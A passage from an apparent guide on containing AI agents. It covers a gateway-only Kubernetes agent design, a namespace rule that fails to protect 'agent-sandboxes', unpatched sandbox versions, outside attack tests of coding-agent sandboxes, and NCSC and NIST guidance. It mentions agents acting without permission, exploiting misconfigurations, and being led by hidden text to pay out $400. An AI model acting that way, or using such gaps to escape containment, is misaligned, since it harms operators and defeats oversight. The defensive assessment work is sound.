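*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) addresses the questions about routes and outages with a worked design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. The agent can reach only the gateway, the language model and DNS, so it has no route to the Kubernetes API.

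That interface also applies its own rules to every request from an agent's account, such as a ban on reducing a running service to zero copies. These rules still apply to an attacker who steals the agent's token and bypasses the gateway. If the interface cannot evaluate a rule, it refuses the request. The shop could get a similar second check by asking its payment provider to cap refunds at $50 per order, no matter who holds the credential.

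Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, and one of the printed rules shows why an assessor should test rules as well as read them. According to the rule's error message, agents may not modify "agent namespaces", the areas of the cluster set aside for agents. But the rule protects only the namespace called "agents", and the design puts the sandboxes in another, "agent-sandboxes". The rule therefore does not stop an agent from modifying the sandbox namespace, though other permissions may.

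Patching delays usually come from the product rather than the software inside it. For almost all the flaws in runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined, the developers announced the flaw and released the fix on the same day. Yet arrakis stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 later releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. The self-hosted version of e2b still lacked the fix for a serious Firecracker flaw 44 days after the fix came out.

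gVisor's users were in a better position, because the project had released its recent fixes 165 to 458 days before the flaws became public. The hosted version of e2b does not disclose which Firecracker version it runs. A customer of such a service should ask for the version in writing.

The question about attestation matters most in the third setting. If the cloud operator runs the program that checks the attestation reports, a hostile operator can approve a false decision point. The payment service should run the check itself or pay an independent party to do so. The assessor can then test this by having an altered image started and confirming that the key service refuses to release the signing key.

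### Tests by outsiders

An assessor can also look for independent comparisons. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), published by the security company Kudelski Security, compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. These rely on different mechanisms, though a buyer might see them as versions of the same thing.

Nono uses Landlock, so the host's kernel enforces its limits. OpenShell adds seccomp and a separate supervisor. Microsandbox and Docker Sandboxes both run code in microVMs. In Docker Sandboxes, each microVM also has a private copy of Docker, according to Sekaran and Selajev's *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*. A coding agent can then build containers without access to the host's Docker. An assessor reading any comparison of these products should check whether a test covers the kernel boundary, the network rules or the handling of keys, since a product may do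 well on one and badly on another.

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* describes a similar test in September 2026, using a project with a fake application and a file full of keys. TNG tried six kinds of attack against Claude Code's built-in sandbox, nono and two of its own products. None of the four blocked every attack, though TNG considers each of them better than no sandbox. TNG had an interest in the outcome, but it reported failures in its own products too.

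Any such result applies only to the version and settings tested, so the assessor should repeat the most relevant attacks on the shop's own installation, using dummy keys.

### What official guidance asks for

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models acted without permission. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent software. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends robust sandboxes, networks that block connections by default, and separation of the agent's execution from the supporting infrastructure and the language model. It also says each agent should have its own identity, short-lived credentials and a named person responsible for it.

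All three settings above fit this advice, but Mascellino's report gives no measure for judging whether a sandbox is robust. The NCSC plans to replace the advice with formal guidance.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. It mainly addresses organisations that train or test such agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It recommends single-use infrastructure, a strict list of permitted network destinations and a monitored gateway for all other access. Builders should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, and should have people and AI systems attack the controls before use.

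None of the document's technical controls specifies an isolation mechanism or a minimum level, so a builder cannot use the document to choose between a container and a microVM. The agencies also leave an incident severity scale to future work.

Their definition of a control incident covers only actions that nobody instructed, and an action caused by hidden text counts as instructed. So if a hostile complaint made the shop's agent pay out $400, the shop would need to handle it under its ordinary security procedures.

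Guidance on identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public how a company should identify its agents, which details an agent's identity must include and how existing standards need to change. A NIST blog post drawing on the replies describes many of the problems as ones that identity systems have had for decades, and recommends building on existing standards. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), the second post in NIST's series on the subject, followed on 27 October with design principles.
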